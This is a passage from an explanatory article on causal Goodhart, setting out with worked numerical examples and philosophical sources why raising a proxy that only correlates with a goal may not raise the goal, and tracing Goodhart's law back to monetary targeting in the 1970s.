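# Causal Goodhart: when raising a proxy does not raise the goal it correlates with

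## What is the difference between observing a proxy and changing it?

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a proxy to get more of a goal it correlates with, but the goal does not increase because the proxy does not cause it. For example, a high barometer reading in the morning is a fair sign of sunshine in the afternoon. If someone opens the case and pushes the needle up to that reading, rain is as likely as it was before. The reading and the sunshine are correlated because air pressure affects both, and moving the needle by hand does not change the air pressure.

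Philosophers have used the barometer as an example for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes a version from a 1969 work by Jeffrey, in which a drop in pressure first lowers a column of mercury and shortly afterwards brings a storm. The example is good for learning because it is easy to see that the falling mercury doesn't cause the storm. Causation is much harder to judge with exam results or blood tests, so exact terms help.

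### The terms

The goal, written G, is what a decision-maker wants more of. For a family planning a day out, G is sunshine. The proxy, written M, is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal because they have seen the two go together. For the family, M is the barometer reading. People use proxies when the goal is slow to appear or hard to measure. The family can read the barometer at breakfast, before they can see the afternoon's weather.

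The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines two events as independent when the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities, and as correlated otherwise. For example, suppose pressure is high on 50 of 100 days and low on the other 50, and a perfect barometer reads high on exactly the high-pressure days. If the sun shines on 40 of the high-pressure days and 10 of the low-pressure days, a high reading and sunshine each have a probability of 0.5. They would coincide on about 25 days if they were independent, but they coincide on 40, so they are correlated.

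A common cause, or confounder, is a variable X that influences both the proxy M and the goal G, as air pressure influences both the needle and the sky. Anyone who knows the pressure learns nothing more about the afternoon's weather from the needle. Philosophers say that X "screens off" M from G, a term that goes back to Hans Reichenbach. But in practice, X is often not recorded. A person with a barometer and a window who has never heard of air pressure sees only that M and G rise and fall together.

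A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The barometer's graph has two arrows:

M ← X → G

"Direct" here depends on which variables the diagram includes. High pressure clears the sky through sinking air and thinning cloud, so if cloud were added to the diagram, the arrow from X to G would have to pass through it. The arrows that a graph leaves out matter at least as much as those it contains. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that drawing an arrow only allows for an influence of any strength, while omitting one asserts that there is none. In the barometer's graph, the stronger assumption is therefore the missing arrow between M and G.

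A structural equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a gas grill, in which the flame depends on the gas and the igniter:

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

The gas level runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the igniter is 1 if someone presses it and 0 if not. By convention, the effect goes on the left of the equation and its causes go on the right. Unlike in ordinary algebra, this order matters. Pearl illustrates this with an equation that gives the severity of a symptom as a multiple of the severity of the disease, plus other factors. Rearranging the equation to put the disease on the left is still correct algebra, but a reader might then think the symptom causes the disease. The geneticist Sewall Wright addressed this problem in the 1920s by drawing arrows alongside his equations.

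### Changing a variable from outside

Intervening on a variable means changing it from outside, so that its usual causes no longer set its value. Mathematically, the modeller replaces the variable's own equation with a fixed value and leaves every other equation as it was. On the graph, this removes all the arrows that point into the variable and keeps those that point out of it.

The grill shows what follows. Suppose that the gas is connected, the knob is on high, the cook has pressed the igniter and the meat is on. The gas level is then 3, the flame is 3, and the meat comes out well done. Now somebody sets the flame to low by some means that bypasses the gas and the igniter (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests kerosene and a match). The equation for the flame gives way to

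Flame = 1

and the modeller solves the system again. The meat comes out rare, because its equation still contains the flame. The gas level stays at 3, because nothing in its equation has changed. An intervention alters what lies downstream of the variable and leaves everything upstream alone.

In the barometer example, the same step replaces the equation that tied the needle (M) to the air pressure (X) with "M = high". This removes the arrow from X to M. The arrow from X to the weather (G) stays, and no arrow leads out of M, so the weather is the same as it would have been anyway.

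The new value has to come from outside the system. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. On their view, the correlation between dial and storm should vanish once a person freely sets the dial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* raises an objection. An experimenter might look at the air pressure and then freely choose to set the dial to match it. The dial would still agree with the weather, even though it had no more influence on storms than before. The right condition is therefore that the dial is set in a way that has no connection with the pressure, such as by a randomizing device, rather than that it is set freely. Randomized drug trials rest on the same idea. A coin flip decides who takes the drug,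 so education and health insurance no longer affect who takes it, as they normally would.

### What to expect on seeing m, and on setting m

In standard probability notation, P(G | M = m) is the probability of the goal G given that the proxy M is observed at the value m. This notation has no way to express the probability of the goal when someone sets the proxy, so Pearl added one. P(G | do(M = m)) is the probability of the goal if someone set the proxy to m for the whole population, whatever value each case would otherwise have had.

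We can compute both quantities from the hundred imaginary days. The first two rows of the table describe those days with a barometer that nobody has touched, and the other two describe the same days with the needle fixed in place.

| Needle | Reading | Days | Sunny days | Share sunny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | High | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Free | Low | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Fixed at high | High | 100 | 50 | 50% |
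| Fixed at low | Low | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Somebody who sees a high reading on an untouched barometer can infer that the pressure is high. The chance of sun on high-pressure days is 0.8, so P(sunny | M = high) is 0.8. Somebody who sets the needle to high can infer nothing about the pressure from it. Half of those days have high pressure and half have low pressure, when the chance of sun is 0.2. P(sunny | do(M = high)) is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as on a day picked at random.

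The average causal effect of the proxy on the goal is the difference between the goal's average when the proxy is set to one value and its average when the proxy is set to another. For the barometer, that is the difference between the last two rows, 50% minus 50%, or zero. A decision-maker who took the 60-percentage-point difference between the first two rows as the benefit of pushing the needle from low to high would overestimate that benefit by all 60 points.

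The two quantities can also agree. Someone who sees a low flame under the meat should expect it to come out rare, and so should someone who sets the flame to low, because the flame cooks the meat and the gas affects the meat only through the flame. Pearl proves that in a simple chain of causes, seeing and setting give the same answer if nothing that influences the proxy also influences the goal by another route. This condition is easy to break without noticing. A cook who lights the grill only when there is meat on it is a common cause of the flame and the meat's presence, and then even the grill's records overstate the effect of the flame alone.

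The records alone do not show any of this. Suppose the needle did drive the weather, so that a high reading produced sun four times in five and a low reading one time in five. Someone who recorded readings and weather for a hundred days without touching the needle could fill in the same first two rows. Only the fixed-needle rows would differ, since fixing the needle at high would now bring 80 sunny days. In Pearl's medical example, a doctor cannot learn from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. The doctor needs an experiment or assumptions about what causes what, and Pearl holds that every causal conclusion from purely observational data rests on at least one assumption that cannot be tested with that data.

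People can also act on a proxy without changing it through selection, which means choosing among existing cases by their proxy value. A family that waits for a high barometer reading before packing a picnic is selecting, and will have sun on four outings in five. This works even though the barometer's needle does not affect the weather.

### Goodhart's law

The "Goodhart" in the name refers to the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Most people know the idea in a later wording, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) quote in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong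 form, in which it harms the goal. Their results depend on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. The direction of causation between the two is a separate issue, and the adage covers both issues without distinguishing them.

In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant proposed that at least four mechanisms lie behind Goodhart's law. He illustrated each with basketball, usually with height as the proxy and playing ability as the goal.

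- In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal, so that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, whose height Garrabrant gives as 6 feet 3 inches.
- In extremal Goodhart, cases with an extreme proxy value differ so much from ordinary ones that the old relationship may no longer hold, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, who needed leg braces to walk.
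- In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal correlate without the proxy causing the goal, so that raising the proxy may do nothing for the goal, as when someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball.
- In adversarial Goodhart, a decision-maker who optimises a proxy gives other people a reason to bend it to their own ends, as when a hopeful player lies about his height.

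Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, kept the four names, though they worded the causal one differently, and noted that the four often occur together. They also distinguished regressional and extremal Goodhart, which need only selection and can spoil a choice among cases that nobody has altered, from causal Goodhart, which needs an intervention. *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses the same contrast to identify causal Goodhart, since the problem occurs when someone raises the proxy themselves but not when they only pick a case where it is already high.

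## Why can changing the proxy leave the goal where it was?

Whether raising the proxy M also raises the goal G depends on why the two correlate. Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection*, give three reasons two variables can correlate: one influences the other, a hidden common cause influences both, or the way the sample was selected makes them correlate. Influence can run in either direction, and a correlation in a short record may also be a coincidence, so there are five possible explanations.

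### Five reasons for a correlation

The proxy may cause the goal:

M → G

A gardener who wants more tomatoes can use soil moisture as a proxy. Dry soil goes with a poor crop because the plants need water to fill their fruit, so do(M = moist) raises the crop, at least until the soil is waterlogged. The arrow from M to G can stand for many steps inside the plant that the gardener doesn't need to know. David Papineau (2025) points out in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* that a study can leave out such intermediate steps and still be right that M causes G. Leaving out a common cause of M and G can make that conclusion wrong.

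The goal may also cause the proxy:

M ← G

The fuel in a car's tank (G) determines the reading on the gauge (M). A driver can make the gauge read "full" by pushing the needle, or by lifting the float in the tank that passes the fuel level on to the needle, but neither adds fuel. Manheim and Garrabrant call pushing the needle metric manipulation and lifting the float an intermediary intervention. Their example of metric manipulation is a teacher who changes pupils' grades. The pupils have learned nothing more, and the grades have become a worse guide to who has learned what. Similarly, a driver whose needle is stuck at "full" can't tell from the gauge when the tank runs low.

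A common cause may influence both, as with the barometer and the weather:

M ← X → G

In an office, M might be the hours that people stay late, G their output and X their motivation. Motivated people stay later and also produce more. If the late hours themselves add nothing, a manager who makes everybody stay until eight o'clock will increase the hours but not the output, because the rule doesn't change anyone's motivation. Papineau gives a medical example. Anxious people tend to have higher blood pressure, but he asks the reader to imagine that social class causes both and that neither affects the other. In that case, calming people down would not lower their blood pressure.

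The sample may also leave out some of the cases:

M → S ← G

S stands for whether a case gets into the sample. Two arrows point to S, so statisticians call it a collider. Suppose a town once had 400 restaurants, 100 for each combination of plain or lavish decor with good or poor food. The 100 plain restaurants with poor food closed, because diners would accept plain decor or poor food, but not both. A visitor now finds good food in all 100 of the remaining plain restaurants but in only 100 of the 200 lavish ones. Plain decor has become a sign of good food, but it doesn't affect the cooking, so an owner who replaces lavish decor with plain decor won't improve the food.

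Such a change can look like a success to anyone who sees only the survivors. If all 400 restaurants had been plain from the start, the 200 with poor food would have closed, and the share of good restaurants among the survivors would have been 100% instead of 67%. The town would have had 200 good restaurants either way. Carey and colleagues make the same point with two variables that are each 0 or 1, in a sample containing only cases where the two are equal. The second variable is 0 in half of the sampled cases. Setting the first variable to 0 everywhere raises that share to 100%, although this does not change the second variable in the population as a whole.

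Selection can also turn a bad sign into a good one. Carey and colleagues note that obesity goes with higher mortality in the general population but could go with lower mortality among hospital patients, because serious disease can make a patient underweight. A doctor who knew only the hospital's records might take high weight as a proxy for survival and try to make patients heavier. Statisticians have known about this kind of bias since Joseph Berkson described it in 1946, but Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, complains that experienced reviewers at respected journals reject papers because they doubt it can occur.

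The last explanation is chance, and its graph has no arrows. Suppose a shopkeeper compares ten weeks of sales figures with twenty other quantities, such as the number of red cars parked in the street. Two unrelated quantities that follow a bell curve will show a correlation of 0.63 or more, positive or negative, in about one in twenty samples of ten. The shopkeeper should expect about one of the twenty quantities to reach that level by accident. If that one is the number of red cars, parking more of them outside will not raise sales. Chance is the one explanation that more data of the same kind can rule out. With a hundred weeks of figures, an accidental correlation of 0.2 or more is as rare as one of 0.63 or more with ten.

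However, a longer record does not remove every coincidence. Papineau repeats the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of the water level in Venice and the price of bread in London, which have both risen steadily since 1800. Any two quantities that keep rising will correlate, so another century of rises would not remove the correlation. Lowering the price of bread would still not lower the water level.

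### A model with numbers

Several of these explanations can hold at once. In the office example, working late might increase output a little, while motivation accounts for most of the correlation. A linear model, in which every effect is a fixed amount per unit, shows how much the observed relationship can then differ from the effect of changing the proxy.

Let each variable stand for the difference from its average, so that all the averages are zero. Motivation X has a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The other two variables follow these equations:

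M = X + noise of variance 1

G = bM + 2X + noise of variance 1

The noise terms stand for everything else that affects hours or output, such as a train timetable or a slow computer. They are independent of X and of each other, and all the variables follow a bell curve. Raising everybody's hours by one unit changes average output by b, which is the effect the manager needs to know.

An analyst with records of M and G but not of X would usually fit a straight line to the data. Its slope is the covariance of M and G divided by the variance of M. Covariance is the average product of two variables' differences from their means, and it is positive when the two tend to be high together.

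1. The variance of M is 1 from motivation plus 1 from noise, which makes 2.
2. The covariance of M and G has one part for each term in the equation for G. The term bM contributes b times the variance of M, or 2b. The term 2X contributes twice the covariance of M and X, which is 1, so it adds 2. The noise is independent of M and adds nothing. The total is 2b + 2.
3. Dividing 2b + 2 by 2 gives a slope of b + 1.

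Pearl gets such results by following the arrows, a method that Sewall Wright published in 1921. For each path between M and G, the analyst multiplies the numbers on its arrows by the variance of the variable where the path starts, then adds up the results. The path M → G gives b × 2, and the path M ← X → G, which starts at X, gives 1 × 2 × 1. The sum is again 2b + 2. Wright's method skips any path on which two arrowheads meet, because a collider creates no correlation until somebody selects on it.

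The slope is too high by 1 because of what late hours reveal about motivation. Half of the variance in M comes from X, so a person who stays one unit longer than average is, on average, half a unit more motivated. Each unit of motivation adds 2 to output, so half a unit adds 1. If the manager sets the hours, they no longer reveal anything about motivation, and average motivation stays at zero. Writing E for an average, the two cases are:

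E(G | M = m) = (b + 1)m

E(G | do(M = m)) = bm

The table gives the results for four values of b. The last two columns compare people the analyst observes two units above the average with an office where the manager has moved everybody to that level.

| Effect b | Observed slope | Correlation of M and G | Average G where M is seen to be 2 | Average G if everyone's M is set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
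| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.71 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

When b = 0, late hours have no effect on output. The variance of G is then 5 (4 from motivation and 1 from noise), and the correlation between M and G is 2/√(2 × 5), or about 0.63. The fitted line has a slope of 1, even though setting M has no effect on G.

With b = 0.25, the proxy does cause the goal, but the slope of 1.25 is five times the true effect. An error that large can make a losing policy look worthwhile. Suppose each unit of extra hours costs the firm the value of one unit of output. A manager who relied on the slope would expect a net gain worth 0.25 units of output for each unit of extra hours, but the firm would lose 0.75.

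With b = −0.5, late hours tire people and lower their output. The observed slope is still positive, at 0.5, because the people who stay late are more motivated, which more than offsets their tiredness. The manager sees that people who stay later produce more, extends everyone's hours and gets less output than before. Within any group of equally motivated people, those who stay later produce less. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Pearl shows that in a linear model it can arise when the direct effect and the part due to the common cause have opposite signs. In the office, the part due to motivation is 1, so the slope has the wrong sign for every b between −1 and 0.

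With b = −1, the two parts cancel exactly, so hours and output are uncorrelated. Each extra unit of hours still reduces output by a full unit, but an analyst who sees no correlation might conclude that a rule about hours would at least be harmless. This violates the Faithfulness Condition, the assumption that causally linked quantities also correlate. Papineau thinks exact cancellation would be a freak occurrence, but he warns that approximate cancellation can easily mislead researchers, who have to judge independence from limited samples.

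The error of 1 depends on the numbers chosen for the model. It is the effect of motivation on output, 2, multiplied by the extra motivation expected of someone who stays one unit longer, 0.5. If train timetables and other accidents had more effect on when people went home, staying late would be weaker evidence of motivation. With noise of variance 3 instead of 1 in the equation for M, only a quarter of the variance in M would come from X, and the slope would be b + 0.5. The error disappears only if X does not affect M or does not affect G. An analyst with records of X could take motivation into account, but someone who has only M and G cannot tell how large the error is.

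### When the goal drives the proxy

The same arithmetic works for the fuel gauge. Let the goal G have a variance of 1, and let the proxy be a noisy reading of it:

M = G + noise of variance 1

The covariance of M and G equals the variance of G, which is 1. The variance of M is 2, so the slope of G on M is 0.5. Half of the variation in the readings is noise, so when a reading is one unit above average, we expect the goal to be half a unit above average. Setting M has no effect on G, because M is not a cause of G.

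The correlation in this model is 1 divided by the square root of 2, or about 0.71. That is almost the same as in the office with b = 0.25, where longer hours do raise output, and higher than in the office with b = 0. A decision-maker who chose the proxy with the highest correlation could easily choose one that has no effect on the goal. For example, the reading on a good measuring instrument correlates closely with the quantity it measures, but pushing the needle does not change that quantity, because the influence runs from the quantity to the reading.

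### Why more records of the same kind do not help

A larger sample would not distinguish these cases. Suppose an analyst has so many records that sampling error no longer matters. In these records, M has a variance of 2, G has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 2. The office model with b = 0 produces these values, but so do other models.

| Graph | Equations | Change in G when someone raises M by 1 |
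|---|---|---|
| M → G | M has variance 2; G = M + noise of variance 3 | +1 |
| M ← G | G has variance 5; M = 0.4G + noise of variance 1.2 | 0 |
| M ← X → G | X has variance 1; M = X + noise of variance 1; G = 2X + noise of variance 1 | 0 |
| M ← X → G, and M → G | X has variance 1.5; M = X + noise of variance 0.5; G = −0.5M + 2X + noise of variance 1.5 | −0.5 |

If all the variables follow bell curves with an average of zero, the two variances and the covariance determine the whole joint distribution of M and G. The four models therefore give every combination of hours and output the same probability, and each has a slope of 1 and a correlation of 0.63. A million more records would allow more precise estimates of the three numbers, but they would fit all four models equally well. Econometricians call this an identification problem and distinguish it from the problem of a small sample, which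 more data can solve.

A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a causal graph. Columbia Public Health's *Path Analysis* warns that a path model can fit its data even when its causal hypothesis is wrong, and that correlations cannot indicate the direction of an effect. For graphs without hidden variables, the 2021 paper *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* explains that two graphs imply the same pattern of independence if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same "v-structures", which are places where arrows from two unconnected variables meet. M → G and M ← G imply the same pattern because they connect the same pair and neither has a v-structure. In general, an analyst can use observational data to tell such graphs apart only by assuming something about the shape of the noise or of the equations.

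Papineau infers the direction of causation from the noise terms. The same equations can be rearranged to put either variable first, but he argues that the noise terms must be independent of each other in the right causal order. With three or more variables, this test can rule out some orders. It does not help with the first two rows of the table, where both orders pass because the noise left over after predicting G from M is independent of M, and the same holds with M and G swapped.

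The difficulty extends beyond bell curves and straight lines. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) studied the general gap between observing and intervening. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises their result as showing that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not fully determine the effects of interventions.

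The analyst doesn't know the graph. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proves that the graph and the observed distribution together determine the effect of every intervention if the model is Markovian, meaning that the outside influences on its variables are independent of one another. If M → G were the whole graph, the slope of 1 would be the effect of raising M on G, but if the whole graph were M ← G, raising M would have no effect on G despite the same slope.

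If a manager changed the hours of a randomly chosen part of the office, each extra unit of hours would raise that group's average output by 1 under the first model in the table and lower it by 0.5 under the last. Under the other two models, output would stay the same. If the manager saw no change, they could drop the rule without finding out whether output drives hours or motivation drives both.

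## Does it matter how the proxy is changed?

A modeller can set the proxy M directly by replacing its equation, but a manager who wants people to stay later has to use some lever A, such as a rule or free supper. Levers usually change more than the proxy. If any of those other changes affect the goal G, two managers who use different levers can raise hours by the same amount and get different output.

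### Adding up the routes

A lever can reach the goal through the proxy, by some other route, or both:

A → M → G, and A → G

The arrow from A to G stands for every route that bypasses M. In a linear model, the contributions add up:

effect of A on G = (effect of A on M) × (effect of M on G) + effect of A on G by other routes

In the office example, each extra unit of hours adds 0.25 to output and each unit of motivation adds 2. The manager has three ways to raise everyone's hours by 2 units. A rule that people stay until eight annoys them a little. The same rule with a guard at the door annoys them more. Free supper at half past seven pleases them.

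| Lever | Change in hours | Effect on output through hours | Change in motivation | Effect on output through motivation | Total effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | +2 | +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Rule with a guard | +2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Free supper | +2 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +1 |

Although the proxy causes the goal here, the plain rule leaves output unchanged because the loss of motivation cancels the gain from the extra hours. With a guard at the door, the loss outweighs the gain and output falls. Similarly, a drug can improve a blood test while making patients worse, which medical statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

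The supper could mislead the manager in the opposite direction, because it would raise output by 0.5 even if late hours had no effect on output. A manager who attributed the gain to the late hours might replace the supper with a rule, which is cheaper, and lose the gain.

Hours can still raise output even though the plain rule fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deals with such cancellations by distinguishing a total cause from a direct one. A variable is a total cause of another if changing it changes the other once the effects along all routes are combined. It is a direct cause if changing it changes the other while everything else in the model is held fixed. By the same reasoning, if the manager could keep motivation steady while imposing the rule, output would rise by 0.5.

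### Clean and unclean levers

The effect of M on G is easiest to measure with a lever that changes M and nothing else that matters. The philosopher James Woodward set out conditions for such a lever in 2003. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, gives three:

- A takes over the setting of M, so that M no longer depends on its usual causes.
- A does not affect G by any route that bypasses M.
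- A is independent of anything else that affects G by a route that bypasses M.

A manager who offers supper only to the most motivated team violates the last condition. That team would have produced more anyway, so comparing it with the others overstates the supper's effect.

A placebo effect breaks the condition that the lever must affect the goal only through the proxy. Suppose a doctor gives patients a drug that does nothing, but being treated helps them recover. The patients who take the drug do better, even in a randomized trial, because randomization can't stop the act of giving the drug from affecting recovery by a route other than the drug itself. Philosophers call such a lever "fat-handed" or "ham-handed".

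Changing a proxy weakens its correlation with the goal less if the proxy's usual causes still affect it. For example, if experimenters give people random amounts of money on top of their wages, income still depends on education and the other things that normally affect it. The extra money is unrelated to those causes, so the experimenters can still learn its effect by comparing people who received more with people who received less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a soft intervention.

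If a lever is independent of the other causes of G and affects G only through M, the last term of the formula is zero. The manager can then divide the change in output by the change in hours to get the effect of an hour. In the office, such a lever that raised hours by 2 would raise output by 0.5, so the division would give the correct answer, 0.25. The same division gives 0 for the plain rule, −0.25 for the rule with a guard and 0.5 for the supper.

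A manager who also recorded motivation could subtract its contribution and recover 0.25 from any of the three. Dong mentions this kind of correction as a reason not to dismiss unclean levers altogether. But a lever that affects five variables can add five terms to the formula, and the manager has to know about all of them.

### When the proxy is a sum of parts

Sometimes the effect of M on G has no single value. Suppose M is the total amount of two substances in the blood, L and H. Each unit of L takes one point off a patient's health score, while H has no effect. The patient starts with 130 units of L and 70 of H, and two diets each lower the total by 10 units.

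| | L | H | Total (M) | Change in health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 130 | 70 | 200 | – |
| First diet | 120 | 70 | 190 | +10 |
| Second diet | 130 | 60 | 190 | 0 |

A diet that cut H by 15 and raised L by 5 would also bring the total to 190, but the patient would lose 5 points. So we can't say how lowering M by 10 would affect health without knowing how H and L change.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call this kind of change ambiguous. In their hypothetical example, researchers recommend low-cholesterol diets without knowing that total cholesterol has two parts, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Total cholesterol is "medium" when one part is high and the other low, but the risk of heart disease is 10% if HDL is the high one and 80% if LDL is.

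Spirtes and Scheines's figures imply that 48% of the whole population has heart disease, as does 61% of the people whose total cholesterol is already medium. Bringing everyone to medium could reduce the rate to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on the diet or drug. A randomized trial would measure the effect of whatever method the researchers used, but it wouldn't show that another method could have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines think it is more honest to report the whole range or to answer "can't tell".

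The ambiguity can also be harmless for one goal but matter for another. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol: 10% if it is low, 30% if medium and 80% if high. Every way of reaching a medium total therefore gives a 30% risk. But the risk of another disease depends only on HDL, and is 90% if HDL is high and 20% if it is low, so for that disease it still matters how the total is changed.

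Holding one part fixed doesn't make the total a cause because, as Dong points out, anyone who then changes the total is only changing the other part. If the parts have very different effects, it is better to drop the total and study them separately.

### Does obesity have an effect?

The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman made a similar argument about obesity in 2008. Studies of obesity and mortality usually compare people by body mass index (BMI) without specifying how a person's BMI would be changed. Exercise and liposuction might bring the same person to the same BMI but leave them with different chances of dying. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes their conclusion that the outcome for someone assigned a BMI of 20 is "too vague a concept". On this view, "the effect of obesity" is undefined until someone specifies how the weight is lost.

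Some evidence suggests that the method matters. *Liposuction does not improve cardiovascular risk factors* (2004) reports that surgically removing about 7 kg each, on average, from 15 obese women did not significantly improve their risk factors. The study was small and measured risk factors rather than deaths. Mohammed, Cohen and colleagues (2008), in *Long-term Effects of Large-volume Liposuction on Metabolic Risk Factors for Coronary Heart Disease*, also considered whether inflammation after surgery could have hidden a benefit. By contrast, *Intentional Weight Loss and All-Cause Mortality*, which pooled randomized trials of weight loss, reports lower mortality among people assigned to lose weight. However, some of the comparison groups received drugs or exercise training, so the trials did not isolate the effect of weight.

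The results differ again when nobody chose how the proxy would be changed. According to *Intention to Lose Weight, Weight Changes, and 18-y Mortality in Overweight Individuals*, several long-term population studies found that mortality among overweight people who lost weight was equal to or higher than among those whose weight was stable. The prevailing explanation is confounding, for example by serious illness.

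Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the conclusion that the effect is undefined. He says do(obesity = x) refers to an imaginary minimal change, in which nature sets a person's fat to x and leaves diet, exercise and everything else alone. Nobody can make such a change, but he doesn't consider that an objection. A driver can't change a tyre's pressure without changing its volume, temperature or amount of air, yet pressure still affects how bumpy the ride is.

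Dong distinguishes two problems that could each produce these inconsistent results. Exercise may help the heart by routes other than weight loss, which would make the lever fat-handed, though obesity may still have a definite effect. Or fat in different parts of the body may have different effects, so that body weight, like total cholesterol, combines things that should be considered separately. Liposuction removes fat from under the skin, so the disappointing result in the 15 women fits either explanation. Dong notes that deciding between them depends on the physiology of fat tissue, which Hernán and Taubman did not discuss. Their argument therefore shows that researchers should name the lever they study, but not that obesity has no effect of its own.

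### Is it enough to ask whether the lever works?

Hernán and Taubman suggested that research meant to inform policy might do better to study behaviours such as diet and exercise than obesity itself. This is good advice for someone considering a single intervention. The manager needs to know whether the supper raises output, and can read that from the last column of the office table without any theory about hours.

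An intervention that changes a proxy can affect the goal even if the proxy itself does not. Pearl writes that if smoking turned out to have no effect on cancer, we could conclude that higher cigarette taxes would not reduce cancer. This conclusion also requires assuming that the tax could affect cancer only through smoking. If the tax left smokers with less money for alcohol, and drinking caused cancer, the tax could still reduce cancer.

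However, testing one lever gives little information about the next. A manager who has tested only the supper has no figure for overtime pay, but one who knows that an hour adds 0.25 can work out what the extra hours would contribute and then needs to find out only what else the pay would change. Pearl defends research on smoking itself for this reason. Smoking affects the body in much the same way across cultures, while the effect of cigarette advertising depends on how people respond to it. Dong adds that a country's mortality may be easier to forecast from a few causes such as obesity and hypertension than from a long list of habits.

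A lever can also be as vague as a proxy. "Exercise for at least half an hour a day" covers a stroll and a hard run, and Pearl notes that such partly specified actions have a range of effects instead of one. In the office, "make a rule" covered the versions with and without a guard. Naming the lever narrows the range of effects, but someone still has to check that the lever they pull is the one that was tested.

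### Cartwright's doubts

In *Causality, Invariance, and Policy*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that causal knowledge is much help in predicting what a policy will do. She argues that the clean interventions in causal theory belong to controlled experiments, whereas real policies usually change several causes of the goal at once, and often how those causes work as well. A real causal relation can also stop holding when the surrounding institutions change. Cartwright gives an example from John Stuart Mill, who conceded that putting women in positions of authority might turn out badly in the society of his day, but thought the result would probably change if women had the education and opportunities to develop their abilities.

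In Cartwright's view, prediction is made possible by invariance, which means that a relation stays the same when a policy is introduced. She discusses a study of wealth and health among elderly Americans by Adams, McFadden and other economists, which used two tests. The first looked for correlations between status and health with other causes held fixed, and the second checked whether those correlations stayed the same throughout the data period. Cartwright reads the first as a test of causation, and passing the second as a weak sign that the relation might be useful for policy.

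She then argues that a relation does not have to be causal to be invariant. Suppose someone could raise the air pressure on all hundred days in the barometer example. The barometer would read high every day, and 80 days would be sunny. The records show the same 80% for high readings, so the correlation would predict the result correctly without being causal.

In reply to Cartwright's objection about real policies, Pearl points out that his methods can also calculate the effect of a policy that changes several things at once, provided the model includes those changes. This helps only as far as people can foresee what a policy will change, which Cartwright doubts. But her argument about non-causal relations also leaves a need for causal knowledge. The correlation between the needle and the sun holds when the air pressure changes but fails when someone pushes the needle. To know this in advance,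 a person has to know that pressure affects both.

Cartwright accepts that causal knowledge is very useful when one can also assume that the relation will remain stable. She credits Kevin Kelly with the point that theories of mechanics also need such assumptions before anyone can use them. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge, for example, has to assume that nobody will remove a pillar.

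## What do the authors of the term mean by causal Goodhart?

Cartwright's worry that a relation may stop holding when somebody bases a policy on it is close to one that Charles Goodhart raised at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes", but he did not distinguish causes from correlations. Scott Garrabrant introduced the term "causal Goodhart" in 2017 for one way in which such a regularity can fail, where the goal does not improve when the proxy is raised. A year later, he and David Manheim defined it as the proxy ceasing to track the goal, though either failure can happen without the other.

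### Goodhart, Lucas and Campbell

The regularity Goodhart had in mind linked the amount of money in an economy to incomes, and so to inflation. Central banks wanted low inflation (G) but could not set it directly, so in the early 1970s many began to set targets for the money stock (M). According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned entry written in the first person as Goodhart, each country tended to choose the measure of money whose relationship with incomes had been steadiest. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and incomes had broken down, and those for the measures chosen as targets had broken down the most.

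The Bank of England had studied the British case. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, fitted equations that predicted how much money people and firms would hold from real income, prices and interest rates. He used data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and then forecast the next ten quarters. If the equations still held, about 95% of the forecasts should have fallen within two standard errors of the true figure. But broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew faster than forecast in nine of the ten quarters, by more than two standard errors in eight of them. Forecasts of narrow money, which is mostly cash and current accounts, missed by that much only twice.

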